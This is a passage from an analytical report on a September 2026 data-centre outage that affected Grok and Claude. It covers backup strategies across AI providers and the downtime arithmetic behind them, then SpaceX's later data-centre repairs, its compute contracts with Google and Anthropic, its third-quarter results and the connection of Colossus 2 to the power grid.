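If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a site they share, and a failure there always stops both, shared failures stop both services for 0.05% of the year, or 262.8 minutes. Each service's remaining downtime, 0.45% of the year, is still independent, so the two overlap by chance for another 0.45% × 0.45% of the year, or 10.6 minutes. Both services are down together for about 273 minutes a year, or four and a half hours, roughly 21 times as long as if all their failures were independent.

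In general, if each service is down for a fraction u of the time, and a fraction s of that downtime comes from the shared site, both are down for:

s × u + ((1 − s) × u)²

| Share of downtime from the shared site | Both services down per year |
|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |

If even 1% of each service's downtime comes from a shared cause, the time without either service is triple what it would be if their outages were independent. A backup is still worth having, because even with a 10% share, it cuts the time without any service from 44 hours a year to less than five.

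These inputs are illustrative. The 99.5% is realistic, since Notebookcheck found published 90-day figures of 99.64% for ChatGPT, 99.4% for the Claude website and 99.5% for Claude's API. But the day after the outage, OpenAI's page still showed 100% for Codex over the same 90 days, so businesses should check how a company calculates such figures before using them in a formula. The 10% is a guess, because no company has published the share of its downtime that comes from one building.

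The calculation also doesn't reflect that failures cluster in working hours, a pattern Chu and colleagues confirmed for OpenAI and Anthropic. If all 44 hours of each service's annual downtime fell within working hours, at 45 hours a week, two otherwise independent services would be down together for about 49 minutes a year instead of 13.

The same researchers saw no correlation between outages at different companies, and suggested using one company's service as a backup for another's. Their data ended in August 2024, long before Anthropic rented machines from SpaceX. Even in that data, ChatGPT had outages on seven of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), compared with about 11% of all days. Chance alone would produce about three shared days. Seven is a small number, and the weekday pattern probably explains some of the excess, but the data are a weak basis for assuming that one company's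 outages are unrelated to another's.

### Providers that can lose a site

Services that share a site do not have to fail together, because a provider with enough spare capacity at other sites can lose one without an outage. Anthropic had suppliers besides SpaceX, and Claude failed only partially. If one of the two services in the example could keep running through nine out of ten failures at the shared site, the time without either would fall from 273 minutes a year to about 38.

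Microsoft's experience offers some support for this. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied 156 serious incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft system that runs AI models. About 96% affected a single endpoint, the address to which software sends requests. In one example, moving traffic to another endpoint raised the share of successful requests and shortened the disruption. About 60% of the incidents began in the software that runs the models and 20% in the infrastructure, such as faulty machines or bad deployment settings.

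The study may make whole-building failures look rarer than they are, because it may have missed the worst incidents. Microsoft rates incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4, and all 156 in the study were rated 2 or 2.5. The loss of an entire site could well have been rated 0 or 1. Engineers resolved only seven of the incidents mainly by rerouting traffic, and Ranganathan and colleagues say recovery from failed machines is limited by spare GPU capacity. A provider that is short of GPUs, as Anthropic was in the spring of 2026, may be unable to keep its service running if it loses one site, even if it has several.

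### Deciding when to switch

A backup helps only after someone notices that the main service has failed. Much of an outage can pass before a status page reports it, as Cursor's customers found. Providers may not know right away either. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, not automatic monitors, first reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. The AI incidents also took about 70% longer to resolve.

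Software can track its own failed requests and switch to another service automatically. Grok's complete failure would have been easy to detect this way, but Claude's partial failure was harder because many requests still worked. For example, if 10% of requests fail and the software switches after three failures in a row, any three consecutive requests have only a 0.1% chance of triggering the switch. A business with little traffic might not switch for hours.

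Measuring the failure rate over time works better, but a long measuring period adds delay. Chen and colleagues describe a Microsoft monitor that raises an alarm when more than 4% of requests have failed over the past 60 minutes. If the failure rate jumped from zero to 10%, the alarm would go off after 24 minutes. A shorter period would reduce the delay but cause more unnecessary switches.

### A third provider

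Gemini was the obvious third choice on September 3, when it had only about 500 reports on Downdetector. If a third service is also available 99.5% of the time and shares nothing with the first two, all three are down together for about 1.4 minutes a year, even if the first two share a site.

But Google had rented GPUs in Memphis too. If Gemini came to depend on them, adding it to Claude and Grok would not reduce the 263 minutes of shared failures. A third provider could also slow down or fail when many other businesses switch to it at once.

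Much of the work is in preparation. A prompt, the instructions that software sends with each request, may work well on one model and badly on another. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, a 2026 paper on moving commercial products between models, explains that this complicates testing, because a poor result may come from an unsuitable prompt instead of a weak model. In its case study, the move also had to preserve quality, speed and cost for existing customers. AI companies withdraw old models roughly every 12 months, so a business that keeps three providers ready may have to repeat this work about three times a year.

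Switching in the middle of a conversation adds another complication, because the backup has to continue from answers a different model wrote. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models from several companies in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They had one model write every answer except the last and a second model write the last, then compared the result with a conversation the second model had written alone. They used 200 conversations from each of two tests, one with questions about a passage of text and one with instructions that accumulated over three turns.

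Most switches made no clear difference. On the test with accumulating instructions, 18 of the 72 possible switches had a statistically significant effect, compared with about four expected by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about 8 percentage points worse when it took over from GPT-5-nano, while GPT-5-nano did 13 points better when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second model often copied the format and patterns, good or bad, already in the conversation.

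These are changes from the backup's own normal performance, so a weak backup could improve by several points and still be worse than the model it replaced. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may handle the switch better. Khraishi and colleagues advise replaying past conversations through the backup before relying on it, and that method is still useful.

Agents may benefit from inheriting earlier work. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) found that a weaker model generally did better when it continued from a stronger model's history than when it did every session itself. In an online shopping task, a small Qwen model gained about 35 points by inheriting the history of a larger model that normally scored about 50 points higher. A business whose main model is stronger than its backup should therefore usually give the backup the record of earlier work, provided that record was saved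 somewhere accessible during the outage.

### The same model through another cloud

A business can avoid most of the prompt problems by buying the same model from two sellers. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, offers Claude. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic's own API failed while Claude on Bedrock kept working, and a small software company moved all its code editor's traffic to Bedrock, according to Neural Inverse's *Claude (Anthropic) Outage* (2026). A business that does this needs a second account, has to build and test another connection, and may have to pay to reserve capacity.

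If a business hasn't reserved capacity with its second seller, that seller may limit its requests just when the business needs them. In September 2025, the software company Cognite reported that Amazon was throttling all its requests to Claude Opus 4. The problem lasted about 23 hours, according to IsDown's *Claude Opus 4 is not working* (2025).

This arrangement also fails if the model itself becomes unavailable. On June 13, 2026, Amazon announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions, to support compliance with a US export control directive. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) shows that Opus 4.8 and other models remained available.

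Bedrock would probably have helped on September 3 if the fault that affected Claude was in a data center that Anthropic rented elsewhere or in Anthropic's own routing software. It would have helped much less if Anthropic had sent a faulty update to every company that sells access to Claude. Anthropic has not published enough detail to tell.

### Smaller models and manual work

The easiest backup that morning may have been another Claude model, because Anthropic's list of affected models, which Pulsetic preserves, did not include Sonnet or the smaller Haiku. A business could have switched to either without signing a new contract, though the answers would have been weaker on difficult tasks. But Sonnet had a separate incident earlier that morning, from 5:37 to 5:56, according to Notebookcheck. A failure of Anthropic's login system or API would also stop every Claude model.

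A company can avoid the shared data centers by running a small model on its own computer. Notebookcheck recommends this over a second subscription and gives the example of Meta's free Muse Glimmer, which needs at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. At one byte per parameter, 24 gigabytes holds fewer than 24 billion parameters, so such a model cannot match the largest ones. One machine can also serve only a limited number of people at once.

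A business that keeps an open-source model as a backup becomes responsible for keeping it working. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source models and traced the main reliability problems to the surrounding software, settings and installation, not to flaws in the models. Someone therefore has to run the backup regularly to find such problems before an outage.

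Some businesses would do better to keep a manual procedure. Suppose a customer-service department receives 300 requests an hour, AI normally answers all of them, and ten employees can each answer six an hour by hand. After three hours without AI, 720 customers are still waiting. The procedure therefore has to specify which requests come first, and employees need enough practice to do the work without AI.

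The choice depends largely on what an hour of downtime costs. Suppose each extra provider costs $50,000 a year to keep ready. In the example with the shared site, the second provider prevents about 39 hours of downtime a year, so it pays for itself if an hour costs more than about $1,300. A third provider prevents only another four and a half hours, so it pays for itself only if an hour costs more than about $11,000.

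## September to December 2026: repairs, deadlines and larger contracts

After the outage, SpaceX worked on more backup equipment for its data centers and connected Colossus 2 to the regional power grid. Musk's promise of corrective action was clearly a response to the outage, but SpaceX had started or planned much of the other work earlier. The outage does not seem to have driven away SpaceX's largest customer, Anthropic, whose contracts were worth up to $120.5 billion by late October, almost three times the June figure.

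### The redesign

About September 9, The Information reported that the rocket engineers now running SpaceX's data centers were taking a very different approach from xAI's fast construction. According to Yang's summary, they were adding backup power and cooling, planning fuller tests before new sites opened, and trying to rely less on temporary equipment. They had also begun redesigning parts of some existing data centers. The changes could slow expansion considerably, though SpaceX might keep some of xAI's fast methods.

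Before a data center opens, technicians can test its backup systems with load banks, large heaters that draw as much power as the computers will. They cut the main power and check that the batteries, generators and chillers take over. A failure at this stage doesn't affect customers. The same test in a hall full of rented GPUs could cause an outage, so operators have to move customers' work elsewhere or test a small section at a time. SpaceX can therefore improve a new building more easily than the ones Grok and Claude already use.

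Longer testing is expensive when customers are waiting. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, so an extra month of testing on a cluster that size would cost $920 million in rent. If the whole cluster stopped for 217 minutes, as Grok did, it would lose about $4.6 million in rent. The extra month would have to prevent about 200 such outages to pay for itself in rent alone.

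Testing looks more worthwhile if outages can drive customers away. If a customer paying $3.1 billion a month left and its machines stood empty for three months, SpaceX would lose $9.3 billion. A month of testing would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that loss by about 10 percentage points.

The timing suggests that the new managers began the redesign before September 3. They had been in charge since late June and had already delayed construction outside Memphis, and a week is very little time to plan changes to several data centers. The outage may still have made the work more urgent or helped them get money for it.

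| Action | Earliest known date | Response to the outage? |
|---|---|---|
| New data center managers | Late June | No |
| Grid power for Colossus 2 | TVA approval on August 20 | No |
| Delayed construction outside Memphis | By September 3 | No |
| Musk's "corrective action" | Promised on September 3 | Yes, but he gave no details |
| More backup and longer testing | Reported about September 9 | Probably planned earlier, at least in part |
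| Larger Anthropic contracts | Terms public by October | Unknown |

Yang reports that Musk had been visiting the Memphis sites almost every week for several months, usually on Sundays. The latest visit, on September 6, came three days after the outage, but he might have gone anyway.

Many of the people doing the work were rocket and Starlink engineers on loan for six to eight weeks. Unless SpaceX extended the loans or sent replacements, no loaned engineers would remain by early November, probably before some of the large equipment arrived.

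### Google's September 30 deadline

After the outage, SpaceX had less than four weeks to deliver Google's GPUs by the deadline. A one-month grace period gave it until about October 30 before Google could leave or accept a partial delivery.

The fee for a partial delivery would fall in proportion to the shortfall, according to Asianet Newsable. If 88,000 of the 110,000 GPUs were ready, for example, Google would pay a fifth less, or $736 million a month. *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Google wanted the machines to help meet demand, so it would probably have preferred a partial delivery to leaving the deal.

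Neither company seems to have announced whether SpaceX delivered everything on time. Colossus 2 had about 440,000 GPUs in June, four times as many as Google had ordered, so SpaceX may only have needed to reassign machines. But Anthropic was also taking more capacity, and some of the GPUs were running Grok.

Later reports suggest that Google remained a customer. On November 26, *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) described Google as one of the companies paying SpaceX billions for computing power. A termination at the end of October is therefore unlikely, but Google could have accepted a partial delivery at a lower fee.

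Even on-time delivery would not have secured the contract for long, because either side can end it by giving 90 days' notice after December 31. Google could leave by the beginning of April 2027.

### Third-quarter results

*SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that SpaceX's revenue for July through September more than doubled to $14.6 billion. The AI division brought in $7.6 billion, or 52% of the total, and overtook Starlink. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the increase to computing leases, the Cursor acquisition and Grok. In the previous quarter, the division took in $2.6 billion in revenue and lost $1.26 billion, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

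One customer, which SpaceX called "Customer B," accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, up from 19.5% in the second. Yang reports in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic on October 29, citing one anonymous person. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that the US government had previously been SpaceX's largest customer.

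The two companies' accounts support identifying Customer B as Anthropic. Customer B paid $5.028 billion in the quarter, and Anthropic reported receiving $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors notes that neither filing connects the two figures. But few companies buy that much computing power on short notice, and Anthropic had already published its agreement with SpaceX.

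The June terms in SpaceX's prospectus set a price of $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion for three months. If Customer B is Anthropic, it paid about $1.3 billion more than that, so it must have rented additional machines by the end of September, though it may have done so before the outage.

### Anthropic's October terms

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, is dated October 26. Yang reports that Anthropic committed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month from December. The reported maximum had risen from about $45 billion in the spring to $84.5 billion in a Wallstreetcn headline from the end of September.

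The payments now come under two agreements, and either company can still end each one on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the dates with those in SpaceX's June prospectus. Either company can now give notice from January 2027 under one agreement and from March under the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May.

| | June prospectus | October terms |
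|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion from December |
| Maximum total | About $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| First possible notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and end of May 2027 |

The longer terms are the best evidence that the outage did not drive Anthropic away. That evidence is limited because the companies have not published the signing dates, and Anthropic may have signed before the outage. Anthropic may also have had little choice, because it needed large amounts of computing power immediately and few suppliers could provide it.

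SpaceX can count on only about $12 billion to $19 billion of the $120.5 billion maximum, or 10% to 15%. Anthropic would pay that amount between December and the earliest dates the agreements can end. The total depends on how the $3.1 billion a month is divided between the two agreements.

Cost also gives Anthropic a reason to leave. It told investors that short-term computing power "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts. The $5.0 billion was about half of its third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure, and Anthropic named that cost as one of two main reasons for a $567 million operating loss. It plans to replace short-term capacity as its long-term sites open. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would replace SpaceX's machines first.

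Delays at those sites could keep Anthropic in Memphis longer. About $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments can be terminated or depends on conditions such as a supplier finding financing or buildings. Anthropic expects to pay only about 2% of that $213.8 billion before October 2027, so it may have little of this capacity when it can first leave SpaceX.

Google and Anthropic, SpaceX's two largest known computing customers, could both leave in early April. A serious outage during the winter would come while they were deciding whether to stay.

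### The price of the lost hours

Anthropic's payments give a sense of the outage's scale. At the June price, 217 minutes of computing power cost about $6.3 million. The same amount cost about $8.2 million at Customer B's third-quarter average and would cost about $15 million at the December price.

This figure is an estimate, not a known loss or refund, and it assumes that every machine Anthropic rented in Memphis stopped for as long as Grok did. If only Colossus 2 failed, the outage affected less than a third of those GPUs, based on the June numbers, and the cost at the third-quarter average would be closer to $2.5 million.

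Anthropic's revenue was $16,956 million in the third quarter, an average of about $22 million per 173 minutes, the length of Claude's disruption. Most of that $22 million was probably not at risk, because subscribers pay by the month and many requests still worked. Customers who pay per request may have sent some of their requests later.

It is unclear whether SpaceX or Anthropic discussed the outage with investors. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) covers the quarter of the outage, and Musk presented the results in a live video on October 20. Headlines about the presentation focused on revenue and profit, and the passages analysts quoted from Anthropic's prospectus concern its costs and contracts.

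Neither company was necessarily required to mention it. US securities rules require companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and $8.2 million is less than 0.06% of SpaceX's quarterly revenue. The risk of losing Anthropic is much more important. SpaceX had warned in its prospectus that data center interruptions could harm the business, and describing interruptions as hypothetical after one has happened can mislead investors.

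The contract could show whether Anthropic was entitled to compensation. In late May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share offerings, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its Anthropic agreements. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX cited the 90-day exit as its reason for not filing them. That argument is harder to make now that the exit is later and one customer provides a third of revenue.

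### Colossus 2 joins the grid

On November 29 Musk wrote that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA's grid "at half a megavolt," or 500 kilovolts, and that the link would supply "almost a gigawatt of additional power." The Daily Memphian reported the next day that Colossus 2 was officially connected to the grid. By then SpaceX had renamed its AI division Super Intelligence, so the newspaper calls it SpaceXSI.

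SpaceX had arranged the connection before the outage. On August 20 TVA's board approved a request for more than 100 megawatts from MZX Tech, the SpaceXAI affiliate that owns the site, Voltgrid News reports. MZX Tech would buy electricity directly from TVA, and SpaceXAI would build the transmission lines and transformers. TVA had not confirmed Musk's figure when Voltgrid News published its report. His figure is consistent with the approval, since "more than 100" sets no upper limit, but it is unclear how much power Colossus 2 now draws.

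High voltage makes it practical to deliver this much electricity because a line needs less current to carry the same power. A gigawatt at 500 kilovolts requires about 1,150 amps in each of the line's three phases, compared with about 3,600 at 161 kilovolts, which TVA also uses. The energy lost as heat is proportional to the square of the current, so the same wire would lose nearly ten times as much at 161 kilovolts.

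Unlike batteries, the grid can also replace a large part of the turbines' output for days. If one power plant or line fails elsewhere in the region, others normally keep supplying electricity. Swings in training load matter less on the grid because a 75-megawatt swing is about 4% of the capacity of the portable turbines in Southaven, but only about 0.2% of TVA's peak demand of roughly 35,000 megawatts.

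Batteries are still necessary to carry the load until standby turbines start. Carrying Colossus 2's current 1,246 megawatts of computers for ten minutes would take about 208 megawatt-hours, or 7% of what the site's 720 Megapacks could hold if each stores 4 megawatt-hours. But batteries have a maximum output. If these take two hours to discharge fully, they can supply about 1,440 megawatts, enough for all the computers, but if they take four hours, they can supply only about 720 megawatts.

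Whether the grid connection provides backup depends on how SpaceX uses it. Mississippi has upheld a permit for 41 turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. If SpaceX had all 41 and a full gigawatt from TVA, and the site needed 1.5 gigawatts including cooling, the turbines could carry 80% of the load when the grid supply failed, and the grid could carry 67% when the turbines failed. In either case, operators could pause training and keep the chatbots running.

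But Musk called the power "additional," which suggests that SpaceX wants it for more computers. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have about 1,530 megawatts of computers by February 2027. With the same allowance for cooling, the grid alone would then cover 54% of the load. SpaceX also agreed in August to remove its 69 portable turbines, so part of the new supply may replace them.

A second power source does not protect against failures in equipment that both sources share. If the TVA line and the turbines feed the same substation, a damaged cable between that substation and a GPU hall will still cut power to the hall, as will a failed transformer or breaker inside the site.

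Yang claimed, without citing a source, that construction work damaged a power line on September 3. If the line ran from the turbines to a substation that could also receive grid power, the new connection might have kept Grok running, provided that batteries carried the load during the switch. If the damage was on the computers' side of the substation, the connection would have made no difference.

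A power connection also cannot fix a broken pump, a faulty network update or a routing error like OpenAI's. The grid can introduce new problems. Lightning on a distant transmission line can lower the voltage for a tenth of a second, long enough to shut down computers without battery protection.

### SpaceX's own AI projects

As the rental business grew, SpaceX cut back some of its own AI work. Udinmwen reports that Musk sidelined projects such as Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator, and warned engineers that "wasting GPUs" could get them fired. Musk also suggested that renting out computing power might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities.

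Anthropic and Google together accounted for less than 45% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, although the article's summary claims that renting computing power to them brings in more than half. The whole AI division, including Grok and Cursor, produced 52%. Yang reports that only two customers exceeded 10%, Anthropic and one that probably represents several government agencies. Google must therefore have been below 10%.

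The claim could soon become true. If Google pays its full fee, it and Anthropic will together pay about $4.0 billion in December. All of SpaceX earned an average of $4.9 billion a month in the third quarter. SpaceX was also looking for other large customers. Its AI unit had held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

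Renting out more GPUs could make Grok more vulnerable to another outage. SpaceX can pause its own training or image generation to free machines for Grok's users, but it probably cannot take back machines it has promised to Anthropic. Keeping spare GPUs for a failure can also look wasteful when each one could earn thousands of dollars a month. Musk's warning may have concerned only careless use, but it gives engineers little reason to keep machines idle.

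No later Memphis outage on the scale of September 3 seems to have made the news by early December. This is encouraging but weak evidence that major outages are rare. If they happened at random once a month on average, the chance of seeing none in three months would be about 5%, but it would be about 37% if they averaged one every three months. Outages that interrupted only training could also have gone unreported, because chatbot users would not have noticed them.
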